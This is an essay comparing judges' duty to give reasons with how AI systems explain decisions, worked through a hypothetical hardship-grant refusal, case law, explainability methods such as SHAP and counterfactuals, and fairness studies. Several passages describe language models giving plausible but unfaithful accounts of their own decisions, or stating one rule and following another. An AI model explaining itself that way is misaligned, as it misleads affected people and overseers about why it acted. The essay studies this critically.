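# Judicial reason-giving as a standard for AI systems that explain decisions to the people affected

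## What judges' reasons are for and how AI decisions get explanations

When judges decide a case, they usually say why. Their reasons may be a few spoken sentences or a hundred printed pages, and lawyers call written reasons an opinion or a judgment. Higher courts check these reasons, and later judges rely on them. A judge who omits reasons the law requires commits an error of law.

Like judges, AI systems now make, or help make, decisions that affect people, such as who gets a benefit, whose job application ranks highest, and whose account a company suspends. The affected person, whose interests the decision changes, may receive a few lines of explanation with the result. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system and answers for its decisions, chooses how those lines are produced. Courts have long experience of telling people why they lost, so their practice is an obvious place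 to look for standards. How far those standards apply to AI systems depends on what judges' reasons are for and where an AI system's reasons come from.

In a hypothetical case, a council uses an AI system to award hardship grants. Applicants must have at least £500 of rent arrears and less than £2,000 in savings, not counting money committed to an essential cost. Ms Osei has £900 of arrears and £2,600 in savings. She says £1,000 of the savings is for a wheelchair repair, for which she has a quote but no invoice. The system refuses her application. Mr Hale had earlier received a grant with £2,400 in savings and a £700 funeral invoice.

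If the £1,000 counts as committed, Ms Osei has £1,600 and qualifies; if it doesn't, she is £600 over the limit. Mr Hale would also have been over the limit without the funeral bill, which brought him down to £1,700. Ms Osei's eligibility therefore depends on whether a quote commits money in the way an invoice does, and the council's rule doesn't specify that.

### What an opinion contains

Most opinions have five parts, though not always under these names: the facts, the issue (the question that divides the parties), the rule, the application of the rule to the facts, and the order, which settles who gets what. In the National Judicial College of Australia's *Judicial Decisions* (2008), a collection of advice from judges to judges, the magistrate Teresa Anderson gives a more detailed outline for criminal cases. It starts with the charges and the ingredients of the offence, followed by a brief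 summary of each side's case to show what they really disagree about. The judge then sets out the undisputed facts, makes a finding on each disputed fact, and applies the law.

A judge writing an opinion on Ms Osei's application would spend little time on her arrears and her bank balance. The judge would identify the issue, which is whether a quote commits money, then explain what "committed" means in the council's rule, apply that meaning to the £1,000, and grant or refuse the application. A letter that reads "Your savings exceed the £2,000 limit" contains an order and part of the rule, but it omits the issue, which is the one thing Ms Osei would want to argue about.

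### Why courts give reasons

In *R. v. R.E.M.* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada briefly listed the purposes of a judge's reasons in a criminal trial. A trial judge had convicted a man of three sexual offences against his stepdaughter. An appeal court threw out two of the convictions because it found the judge's reasons too thin, and the Supreme Court restored both. The first purpose it listed was to explain the decision to the people in the courtroom. The court quoted the English judge Lord Denning, who wrote that a judge who gives reasons "gives proof that he has heard and considered the evidence" and has kept irrelevant matters out. It tied this purpose to the dignity of the accused, and added that prosecutors and victims also need to know why the judge reached the decision.

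Reasons also make appeals workable. A higher court can find a mistake more easily when the judge has stated the facts found and the law applied, and the loser can work out whether an appeal is worth bringing. Ms Osei can't tell from her one-line letter whether the system rejected her quote or never considered it. If it rejected the quote, she should probably get an invoice, but if it never considered it, she should complain that the decision ignored her evidence.

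Judges often stress that writing helps them think. In *Why write judgments*, Gageler recounts that Sir Frank Kitto, who sat on Australia's High Court until 1970, thought this the greatest advantage of writing judgments, because he believed that only the labour of drafting and redrafting gets most judges to think hard enough about a difficult case. American judges say "it won't write" when a result that seemed right turns out to have no respectable argument behind it. Oldfather (2008), in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, accepts that writing usually improves a decision or at worst leaves it alone, but points to psychological research on "verbal overshadowing", in which trying to put a judgment into words makes it worse. The risk is greatest when a decision rests on hard-to-articulate impressions of complicated facts. Writing can improve or worsen a decision only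 while the decision can still change.

Later courts are another audience for judges' reasons. Under the doctrine of precedent, they must follow earlier decisions or at least take them into account, and knowing only who won is nearly useless for that. Oldfather gives the example of a defendant who escapes liability, either because he took proper care or because the injured person was careless too. The defendant may not care which reason the court relied on, but it matters a good deal to anyone who might later be in his position.

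The public also has an interest in seeing that judges do not use their power arbitrarily. In *Wainohu v New South Wales* (2011), the High Court of Australia struck down a statute that let judges make certain declarations without having to give reasons. According to a 2017 paper by a Victorian appeal judge, on the Supreme Court of Victoria's website, the court did so because the exemption was incompatible with the exercise of judicial power. *High Court Special Leave Decisions* (2017), a post on the public law blog AUSPUBLAW, builds on the same case to argue that judges must always give reasons. This goes beyond existing authority, which requires reasons only "ordinarily".

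In practice, courts often decide cases without giving reasons. The common law historically recognised no duty to give them, and the Supreme Court of Canada still finds no absolute rule requiring them. Juries give none. According to Oldfather, one American federal appeals court disposed of roughly sixty percent of its cases between 1989 and 1996 by summary order, a sentence saying that the lower court's decision stands. Giving reasons takes time, so courts do it selectively. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, suggest that people are similarly selective outside court. They expect an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when knowing about a mistake would be useful, and when there is some ground for suspecting one. Ms Osei's case meets all three conditions, since the council can reverse a refusal and Mr Hale's grant gives her grounds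 to suspect a mistake.

### Reaching a decision and defending it

None of these purposes settles whether reasons must describe how the judge actually reached the result. Although ordinary speech does not distinguish the two, this report uses "explanation" for an account of what caused a decision and "justification" for an account of why the decision is right under the rules that govern it.

The legal philosopher Richard Wasserstrom made this distinction in a 1961 book that Oldfather discusses at length. Wasserstrom called the way a judge reaches a conclusion the process of discovery, and the way a judge defends it in law the process of justification. If a judge hit on the answer while looking at a sunset, an opinion that reported this would be accurate but would not help anyone work out whether the answer was right. Wasserstrom therefore thought that people who complain that opinions misdescribe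 judges' thinking misunderstand what opinions are for. Martin Golding, another philosopher of law, compared the judge to the chemist Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed before a fire. Experiments test whether benzene is a ring, and in Golding's view the argument in an opinion tests a legal result in the same way. Golding thought it would be unfortunate if a judge did not sincerely hold the stated reasons, but irrelevant to whether those reasons justify the decision.

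The Supreme Court of Canada partly accepts this view. Reasons need not record every step or show how the judge reached the decision in a "watch me think" fashion. But they must show why the judge made it, which is still a claim about the judge, so the court seems to want the judge's actual grounds.

Oldfather has two objections to a clean separation between deciding and justifying. First, the law often leaves room for either result. Where a competent lawyer could justify both, a justification does not reveal what tipped the balance, and it may hide something improper. In Ms Osei's case, "committed" can be read strictly or generously, so the council could write a decent defence of refusing her or of paying her. If the system had marked her down for her postcode, the defence of the refusal would read exactly the same. Second, the reasons are part of what a court decides, and writing them often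 changes them, so the decision is not complete until the justification is. On this view, deciding and justifying are cleanly separate only in easy cases, where settled law dictates the answer.

It is worth going back over the purposes with a false but respectable reason in mind. An appeal body can still check whether the stated reason supports the result. But the affected person has not learned why she lost, and Denning's assurance about irrelevant matters is worthless. Guidance suffers too: as Oldfather argues, people who arrange their affairs around published reasons will keep getting caught out if something unpublished drives the decisions. Ms Osei might obtain her invoice, reapply and lose again. For these purposes a justification is not enough, and she needs an explanation as well. (Human deciders offer no guarantee of one either. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call people "notoriously inaccurate"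 when they give reasons after the event.)

Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose that an explanation should let an observer work out how far a particular input influenced the outcome. It does so by answering at least one of three questions. In Ms Osei's case, these would be what the main factors in the refusal were, whether an invoice would have changed it, and why Mr Hale, whose case looks so similar, got a different answer.

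### Faithful reasons and convincing ones

Researchers who study AI explanations distinguish "faithfulness" from "plausibility". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced a model's output, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation looks to people. An explanation can have one without the other. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge will act on it.

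*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that some authors call an output "faithful" when it merely sticks to what the user supplied. A letter that is faithful in this sense could report Ms Osei's savings, arrears and quote accurately and still misstate why the system refused her.

Readers cannot tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, since sensible-looking highlights signal a correct answer, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system worked. So neither user satisfaction nor user performance is evidence of faithfulness,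 and Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude people's opinions of an explanation's quality from faithfulness testing.

This conflicts with the usual aim of legal writing, which is to convince. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, and that seems the right way to think about the council. The council will probably avoid an appeal if Ms Osei finds its letter convincing, whether or not the letter is true.

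Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it cannot be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to measure faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks or kinds of input. But nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

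### Three ways an AI decision gets its reasons

Suppose Ms Osei's letter gave a better explanation than the one-liner: "A quote does not show that you have committed the £1,000." At least three arrangements could have produced that sentence, and each has different conditions for it to be the real reason for the decision.

In **a scoring system with an explanation computed afterwards**, a model turns each application into a number, and the system refuses anyone below a cut-off. A separate program then estimates which inputs lowered the number, for instance by deleting them one at a time and recomputing, and a template turns the input that lowered it most into a sentence. The real reason for the refusal is the model's arithmetic, which the council could in principle print in full, but the printout might look nothing like the council's rule. If the council built the model from old casework,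 its weights may reflect invoices, the length of the form, or anything else that correlated with past refusals. The sentence about the quote is faithful to the extent that the missing invoice brought the score below the cut-off.

Methods that give each input its own share of the credit assume that the inputs contribute independently, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out. The grant rule violates that assumption. A £1,000 commitment makes no difference to an applicant with £1,500 in the bank but decides the outcome for one with £2,600. A deployer might avoid the problem by choosing a model simple enough to read directly, but Jacovi and Goldberg caution that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Even with a plain checklist that copies the council's rule, someone would still have to decide when to tick the box marked "committed".

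A language model can decide an application and write its own reasons for the decision. It takes the rule and the application as input and generates text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text before it. If it writes "refused" first, the reasons that follow are post-hoc, meaning they were composed after the decision. If it writes the reasoning first, usually called chain of thought, that reasoning can affect the result but may not.

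"The real reason" could mean two things in this arrangement. It could be the internal computation that made "refused" the likely next word, or a pattern in the model's behaviour, such as that the answer would have been yes with an invoice in the file. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that researchers have defined faithfulness in the first sense but tested something closer to the second, since their tests only compare a model's outputs with one another. The behavioural sense is very useful to Ms Osei because it tells her whether to get the invoice, but it would not reassure her that nothing improper also counted against her. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) contends that language models' explanations of their own answers tend towards plausibility. It hypothesises that training on human feedback may work against faithfulness.

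A language model may write the reasons for a decision made elsewhere. Suppose a scoring model, a fixed rule or a caseworker refuses Ms Osei, and the language model drafts the letter. The real reason for the refusal then lies entirely outside the system that writes the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a similar case, in which a text generator is trained on examples of human explanations and then attached to another model. They say its explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful.

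Similarly, Oldfather observes that most American judges now edit opinions drafted by their law clerks. But a judge reads the draft before signing and can strike out a ground that played no part in the decision. A caseworker with enough time could do the same for Ms Osei's letter, but a scoring model cannot. The letter's faithfulness then depends largely on what the drafting model received. If it had only the file, the rule and the word "refused", a true sentence about the quote would be a lucky guess. If the deployer also supplied a record of what determined the decision, the letter could be at most as faithful as that record.

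## Answering the person who loses

Sir Robert Megarry, an English judge, thought the most important person in a courtroom was the litigant who was going to lose. The winner seldom disputes the reasons, but the loser has to decide whether to accept the result, appeal, or come back with better evidence, and has little to base that decision on except what the judge wrote.

English courts have made this courtesy a legal duty. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (2000), a dispute over a property valuation, the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because the trial judge had preferred one side's expert witnesses without explaining why. *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*, a barristers' compilation from 33 Bedford Row, quotes Lord Justice Henry's ruling that fairness requires the parties, especially the loser, to be "left in no doubt why they have won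 or lost". Two years later, in *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick*, the same court limited the duty. A judge need not discuss every argument or every factor that carried weight, but must identify the issues vital to the conclusion and explain how he or she resolved them.

The duty to give reasons also applies to officials. *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004) concerned a planning inspector's decision. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, asked for conclusions on the "principal important controversial issues" but allowed them to be brief. In June 2024 the Senior President of Tribunals, who leads the judges of the UK's specialist tribunals, drew on all three cases in a practice direction for the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals on matters such as benefits, tax and immigration. Under the direction, reasons are adequate if they tell the parties why they won or lost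 and let an appeal body see whether the tribunal made an error of law.

In *GLAS SAS (London Branch) v European Topsoho SARL & Ors* (2025), the Court of Appeal reviewed a commercial judge's ruling that a Chinese partnership called Xinbo could defend a claim only if it paid €10 million into court and secured the return of a disputed block of shares. The hearing before that judge had lasted about seventy minutes. Xinbo had argued, among other things, that a separate company, Dynamic, was responsible for the worst misconduct in the case. The judge's reply was little more than the words "surreality" and "scepticism". Lady Justice Falk held that these reasons were inadequate, in particular because they hardly engaged with the case of Xinbo, the losing party. As a rule of thumb, she advised less experienced judges to spend more effort on why the loser's case fails than on the attractions of the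 winner's. This is fair, discourages appeals and makes judges more rigorous, since it is easy to accept the winner's arguments "for the reasons they give" without testing them against the other side's.

Canada's Supreme Court has developed a similar requirement for administrative decision-makers, whose work is closer to the council's than a trial judge's is. *Canada v Vavilov* (2019) concerned an official's decision to cancel the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. The court held that officials need not answer every argument, but that if they fail to grapple with a central one, a reviewing court may doubt that they were paying attention to the case. In *Mason v Canada* (2023), it overturned a tribunal's decision about who can be barred from the country on security grounds, partly because the tribunal had not answered important arguments about the statute.

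A 2017 judgment by Mr Justice Peter Jackson of the English family court is probably the purest case of writing for the loser. It is a letter to a fourteen-year-old, "Sam", who wanted to move to Scandinavia with his father. The judge refused, and told Sam in ordinary English how much weight he had given to Sam's wishes and why he thought the father's feelings lay behind many of them. The letter was the whole judgment and included the legal test, which suggests that a judge can write for a lay reader without leaving out the law.

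Some judges would not put the loser first. In *No Judgment*, a lecture he gave as President of the UK Supreme Court, Neuberger (2012) called the public "the real audience". In the talk *Judgment-Writing*, Burrows (2021), a later member of the same court, suggested that the higher the court, the more it should write for people outside the case. So the loser's claim to come first is strongest in the lowest courts, where a decision settles one person's affairs and few others will read it. Most decisions that organisations hand to AI systems are of that kind.

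### From the norm to a letter

The case law can be turned into five steps for whoever designs a refusal letter:

1. Record what the person argued. Ms Osei's bank balance is a fact in her file. Her claim that £1,000 of it isn't spare is an argument, and the system has to store it as one.
2. Pick the point on which the case turned, which for Ms Osei is whether a quote commits money. Burrows's advice to judges is to deal fully with the central arguments and very briefly with the rest.
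3. Answer that point with a reason. "Your £1,000 is not committed" only restates the conclusion.
4. Identify the evidence that fell short and what would have been enough. English judges must also deal with apparently compelling evidence against their conclusion and explain why they don't accept it.
5. Tell the person how to challenge the result, by when, and who will look at it.

Lady Justice Falk did most of this herself in the Xinbo case. She found the first judge's reasons inadequate and remade the decision, again ruling against Xinbo. She listed seven of Xinbo's arguments and worked through them. On the point about separate companies, she replied that Xinbo's own defence was that Dynamic held the shares on its behalf. When Xinbo doubted that it could get the shares returned, she replied that it had the burden of proving this and had filed no evidence. She then said that answering the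 objections was not enough, and explained why the conditions were justified. A deployer could miss this last step. A system that rebuts everything an applicant wrote should still explain the rule and how it leads to a refusal.

Here is a poor letter to Ms Osei, of a kind that many people will have received:

> Thank you for your application. We carefully considered all the information you provided, including your supporting documents. To qualify for a hardship grant, applicants must meet our savings criteria. After a full assessment of your circumstances, we have found that you do not meet these criteria on this occasion. We understand that this will be disappointing.

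It is polite, and every sentence in it could be true. It would also fit any other applicant whom the council refused over savings. And here is a better one:

> We have refused your application for a hardship grant because you have £2,600 in savings and the limit is £2,000. You told us that £1,000 of this is for repairing your wheelchair, and you sent a quote. We do not count money that you have committed to an essential cost, so if we had accepted this, you would have qualified. We agree that the repair is essential, but we did not treat the £1,000 as committed because a quote does not oblige you to pay. An invoice or a signed order would be enough. If you send one within 28 days, we will reconsider without a new application. If you think a quote should count, you can ask for a review within the same 28 days. An officer who had no part in this decision will carry it out.

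With the better letter, she can either accept the council's reading of "committed" and get an invoice, or dispute that reading. The poor letter helps her do neither. The better letter also puts pressure on the council to accept an invoice from the next applicant, because it has now said that one is enough (how far a stated rule binds whoever stated it is a separate matter). Even so, the letter may not accurately describe what produced the refusal.

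### Reasons presuppose a hearing

People can't answer an argument they never received. In *Vavilov*, the Canadian court connected responsive reasons to the right to be heard because it saw reasons as the main way decision-makers show that they have listened. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller went further and defined adjudication by the chance it gives both loser and winner to present proofs and reasoned arguments. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) note in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that if machines can't respond to reasons, automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms on Fuller's view.

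The quality of the council's refusal letter depends on its application form. Suppose the form asks only for total savings and arrears. Ms Osei enters £2,600, the system refuses her, and no letter-writing model can address the wheelchair because nothing in the file mentions it. A free-text box would help. So would a specific question, such as "Is any of this money already set aside for an essential cost?", because people who don't know the rule won't know which facts to volunteer.

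Even with the right boxes, a system can misread what someone wrote. The American Arbitration Association, a large US provider of private dispute resolution, built a check for this into the AI arbitrator it launched in November 2025. The system handles construction disputes that the parties agree to have decided on documents alone. It reads the submissions and summarises each side's claims. The parties can correct the summary before the system analyses the merits and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the final decision.

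The equivalent for Ms Osei would be a screen, shown before any decision, that reads: "You are asking us not to count £1,000 because you need it for a wheelchair repair. You have sent a quote. Is that right?" This takes little effort and catches errors while they are still easy to fix. It also leaves a record of her argument that a reviewer can later compare with the letter. It can't establish that the argument made any difference, because a system could summarise her point perfectly, get her to confirm it, and then decide on her total savings alone.

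### How full the reasons must be

The Senior President's practice direction stresses that reasons should be short. A few succinct paragraphs will sometimes do, and writing more than the case needs is "not in the interests of justice", because it wastes judges' time without helping the parties. Length should be proportionate to the tribunal's resources and to the significance and complexity of the issues. Appeal bodies should read the reasons benevolently. They generally presume that an expert tribunal knows the relevant law, and should uphold a complaint about reasons only if they can't understand how the tribunal reached its material findings.

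I doubt that these allowances carry over to AI systems unchanged. Saving judicial time is a much weaker reason for brevity when a language model can produce ten pages as easily as one. Letters should still be short because the reader, and any caseworker who has to check the draft, has limited attention, but that doesn't justify omitting the point that decided the case. The benevolent reading depends on confidence in trained specialists whose decisions can be appealed. A deployer would have to earn that confidence for a particular system, with evidence that it applies the rule correctly when the letter leaves steps out.

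In the UK, the Senior President recently proposed that, in tax and employment cases where the judge had already given reasons aloud, only the losing party should normally be able to demand full written reasons. The Tribunal Procedure Committee's *Reply to the Consultation on Possible Changes to the Procedure Rules* (February 2026) records that two respondents supported this and fifteen opposed it. One objection was that an employee cleared of misconduct may need to show the tribunal's findings to a future employer. Another was that the tax authority attends every tax hearing and can learn how judges reason, while each taxpayer sees only one. One respondent remarked that litigants who win are delighted but can rarely remember why they won. The Senior President dropped the proposal, and the committee agreed that both sides should be entitled to ask for full written reasons.

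So the person who loses has the first claim to an explanation, but not the only one. Mr Hale, who got his grant, might also want to know why, for instance if the council later queries his funeral invoice.

The committee did accept another proposal, which lets employment tribunals give "summary reasons". Five respondents were in favour and six against, and the opponents feared that people would ask for full reasons afterwards and double the work. The committee answered that judges would stop giving short reasons if they found that these kept leading to requests for full ones. Summary reasons also make it more likely that a tribunal can announce its decision on the day of the hearing, which spares people an anxious wait. Everyone keeps the right to full written reasons on request. This seems a sensible model for the council too, which could send every applicant a short letter and give a fuller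 account to anyone who asks. The fuller account must come from the record of the original decision, not from a language model's new guess at the reasons.

Courts sometimes omit reasons even in important cases. The US Supreme Court often grants or refuses emergency applications without explanation. These applications typically ask it to suspend a lower court's order while the litigation continues. The practice became a public dispute in 2025. That July, in *McMahon v New York*, the court let the Trump administration go ahead with mass dismissals at the Department of Education. The majority gave no reasons, and three justices dissented at length. Nine days later, in *Trump v Boyle*, the court told lower-court judges that its interim orders should inform how they handle similar cases.

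Justice Elena Kagan said publicly that summer that the court should explain itself more often, because explaining is what courts do. Justice Brett Kavanaugh defended the practice, arguing that an opinion written in a hurry can lock the court into a view it might not hold after full argument. That concern is reasonable for a court whose every sentence other judges will study, and it has some bearing on any fast, provisional decision. But it conflicts somewhat with *Boyle*. If an order is too tentative to explain, it is hard to see how lower courts can take guidance from it, and the losing side is left guessing in the meantime. Kavanaugh's argument is also much weaker for the council, because a letter to Ms Osei can be marked as provisional and doesn't bind every court in the country. Neuberger, who holds that decisions without reasons "are scarcely decisions at all", would presumably be unpersuaded.

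### Do reasons make a loss seem fair?

Judges assume that people who lose a case are more likely to accept a decision they understand. Some experiments have tested this, but much of the evidence comes from people who read about somebody else's loss.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran the best-known experiments on automated judges. In the first experiment, run in September 2020, 1,710 people sampled to resemble the US population each read a story about a man named John Smith. He sought a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and he lost in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was "interpretable". Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story, with 5,086 people.

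| Change to the story | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The decision is interpretable | +0.31 | +0.30 |

A hearing and an interpretable decision raised perceived fairness about as much when the judge was an algorithm as when it was human; Chen and colleagues found no significant difference. Together, the two improvements were about as large as the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic judges, so people saw an algorithm that offered both as roughly as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Human judges can also offer both, and people then see them as fairer than the algorithm again. An exploratory analysis suggested that the gap had more to do with doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness than with doubts that it could understand the person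 being judged or give him a voice.

These results are less relevant to refusal letters than they look, because nobody gave John a reason. "Interpretable" meant that the decision followed a flowchart, so that John or anyone else could work out how much each factor mattered. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) summarises a more relevant study, in which people saw both human and machine decisions as fairer when they came with clear, individualised reasons. Such reasons also significantly narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between the two.

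Adding a human reviewer may be an easier way to close the gap. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments in which 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Adding the reviewer eliminated the gap, even when the reviewer barely looked at the case. The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", where nominal oversight lends legitimacy to a flawed automated process.

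### Empty reasons

If people respond to a nominal reviewer, they might also respond to a nominal reason. In a classic 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person had only a few pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 94% if told the person was in a rush, and 93% if told "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. Researchers now call such reasons "placebic".

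Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested the idea on a computer system that gave feedback. They split 189 people into three equal groups and had them practise choosing the best age to claim US Social Security, the state pension, in ten invented scenarios. One group got no explanations of the correct answers, one got placebo explanations that added no information, and one got explanations that reflected how the correct answer depended on things like lifespan and marriage. Everyone then did ten more scenarios without help, for money.

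People found the empty explanations as satisfying as the informative ones, but those who received empty explanations did no better on the test than those who received none. People given informative explanations made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses than those given empty ones. Compared with people given no explanation, they earned significantly larger bonuses, but the difference in errors was not significant. The results show that satisfaction surveys can miss the difference between a useful explanation and a useless one. They don't show that Ms Osei would be content with the poor letter, because this was a learning task in which nobody was refused anything.

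Empty reasons may work less well on her, first because the stakes are higher. When Langer's queue-jumper had many pages to copy, an empty reason worked no better than none, while a real reason still helped. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) suggests that people may accept uninformative explanations because they aren't paying attention. Someone facing eviction will be paying attention. Second, the reasons would come from a machine. Shymanski and colleagues describe one study in which empty explanations increased trust when they seemed to come from a human but not from a machine, and another in which they made human content moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. The evidence is mixed, however. A third study found that empty explanations raised trust in an automated recommendation system as much as real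 ones did.

Together with the finding on human reviewers, these findings give the council an awkward incentive. The easiest way to make an automated refusal look fair may be to have an officer glance at it and sign a letter that explains nothing. No experiment here tested that combination, but some evidence supports each part.

A deployer therefore can't show that its reasons are adequate by showing that people accept them. Complaint rates and satisfaction scores would look fine under human-washing. Understanding is a better target, and it matches the courts' test, which is whether the reader can tell why the case came out as it did. A council could test this directly by giving its letters to people in the position of applicants and asking them why the application failed, what evidence would have changed the result, and what they could do next. Readers of the better letter to Ms Osei should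 be able to answer all three questions, while readers of the poor one could say at most that the decision had something to do with savings.

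## Stating a rule and being bound by it

In the better letter to Ms Osei, the council declined to treat her £1,000 as committed because "a quote does not oblige you to pay". That reason answers her, but it applies equally to the next applicant's quote for a boiler, so the council has already said something about that case.

The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer based his account of judicial reasons on this point. He set it out in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", and restated it in his 2009 book *Thinking Like a Lawyer*.

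### From a reason to a commitment

A reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. Schauer starts with everyday examples. Someone who carries an umbrella "because the forecast is for rain" implies that he will carry one whenever the forecast is for rain. A doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol implies that high cholesterol is a reason to prescribe one to any patient, though other reasons may outweigh it. When a California court refused to treat the sand pile that had suffocated a boy as an "attractive nuisance" (a hazard that lures children), it explained why sand piles in general do not qualify, and so ruled on all of them.

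A statement that covers more than one decision is in effect a rule, and people rely on rules. Schauer therefore compares giving a reason to making a promise. If I tell a friend that I give to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa, he may ask me to support his own charity, which does the same. I owe him an answer, which could be that the charities differ or that I have run out of money. The commitment is presumptive, so whoever wants to depart from the reason has to argue for doing so.

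Courts sometimes fail to keep such commitments. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court ruled against racially restrictive covenants on land, reasoning that private discrimination becomes the state's own action when courts enforce it. That reasoning would also have applied to wills, contracts and trespass claims, but the court was unwilling to extend it to them. According to Schauer, people who call a decision "unprincipled" typically mean that the court is unwilling to follow its stated reason in other cases.

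The council's reason, written as a conditional, comes to this:

> Unless an exception we have stated applies, we refuse an application if the applicant gets under the savings limit only when we leave out money for an essential cost, and the only evidence that the money is committed is a quote.

So the council must refuse everyone in Ms Osei's position who has only a quote. It is also committed to accepting invoices, but only because it wrote in the letter's next sentence that an invoice or a signed order would be enough. Rejecting quotes would not have committed it to that.

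The reason for a rule applies to more cases than the rule itself. When the Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on contraceptives, it reasoned that such laws restrict privacy, and later litigants could then invoke privacy in cases that had nothing to do with contraception. Similarly, the reason "A quote does not oblige you to pay" also counts against treating a friendly understanding with the repairer, or a diary entry for the week the work is due, as an obligation to pay.

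A stated reason can bind a judge even if it did not drive the decision. Schauer thinks that many opinions, perhaps most, are not fully candid. But a judge who decided from sympathy and wrote about quotes will still face lawyers citing the passage about quotes. A scoring model is not bound in this way, because its later scores do not depend on the letters that a template produced from its earlier ones. Language models can also state one rule and follow another. The council therefore has to take on the commitment itself, by recording the rules in its letters and checking later decisions against them.

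### What common explanation methods commit anyone to

Software that explains a model's scores after the fact often uses feature attribution, which divides each score among the model's inputs. The best-known version, SHAP, borrows a technique for dividing a shared cost. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the technique with a taxi ride shared by Alice and Bob, in which Alice has the better passenger rating. If Alice calls the taxi, it costs $10, and Bob adds $10 when he joins. If Bob calls it, it costs $15, and Alice adds $5 when she joins. Averaging what each rider adds across the two orders gives Alice a share of (10 + 5)/2 = $7.50 and Bob a share of (10 + 15)/2 = $12.50.

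SHAP treats the facts about an applicant as the passengers. Their contributions add up to the gap between this applicant's score and the average score:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the applicant's score, φ₀ is the average, and each of the other terms is the contribution of one fact.

Suppose the model has learned the council's rule perfectly, including the exclusion of quotes, and outputs 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal. There are four equally common kinds of applicant, with savings of £1,500 or £2,600 and either a £1,000 quote or a £1,000 invoice. The model refuses one of the four kinds, so its average output is 0.75.

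| Savings | Document | Output | Contribution of savings | Contribution of document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2,600 | Quote (Ms Osei) | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| £2,600 | Invoice | 1 | −0.125 | +0.375 |
| £1,500 | Quote | 1 | +0.375 | −0.125 |
| £1,500 | Invoice | 1 | +0.125 | +0.125 |

Learning only that Ms Osei has £2,600 should lower the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5, and learning the quote as well lowers it to 0. If the quote comes first, it accounts for the drop of 0.25 and the savings account for the drop of 0.5. Each fact therefore gets the average of 0.25 and 0.5, which is 0.375, and 0.75 − 0.375 − 0.375 = 0.

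The arithmetic is correct, but Ms Osei could not work out from her row that there is a £2,000 limit, or that an invoice would bring her under it. Her numbers also depend on who else applied, even when her application and the council's rule stay the same. If nine applicants in ten sent invoices, her savings would contribute −0.275 and her quote −0.675. If nine in ten sent quotes, the figures would be −0.475 and −0.075.

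For Schauer's doctor, high cholesterol is a reason to prescribe a statin even though other things can outweigh it. SHAP could perhaps be defended on the grounds that a negative contribution is a reason of this weaker kind, in this case that quotes count against people. But that is still a general claim, and one applicant's contributions do not establish it, because in a more complicated model the same fact can hurt one applicant and help another.

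A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to an application that would reverse the result. If x is the actual application and d measures how far apart two applications are, the software searches for the x′ that minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x). Ms Osei would have qualified with either £601 less in savings or an invoice instead of a quote. Which change counts as smaller depends on how the designer weighs pounds against documents. If swapping a document counts as much as a £500 change in savings, the software picks the invoice. If it counts as much as a £1,000 change, the letter reads "You would have qualified with savings of £1,999", which is true but doesn't mention the quote.

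If she does get the version about the invoice, she learns that an application like hers with a £1,000 invoice would have succeeded. She doesn't learn that if the repair costs only £580, her savings will count as £2,020 and the council will refuse her again. She could have worked out from the rule itself that she needs an invoice for more than £600.

Counterfactuals have the advantage that the council can check them by running the altered application through the model. But a result may no longer hold after the model's next update, unless the council promises to honour it, as it did for 28 days in the better letter.

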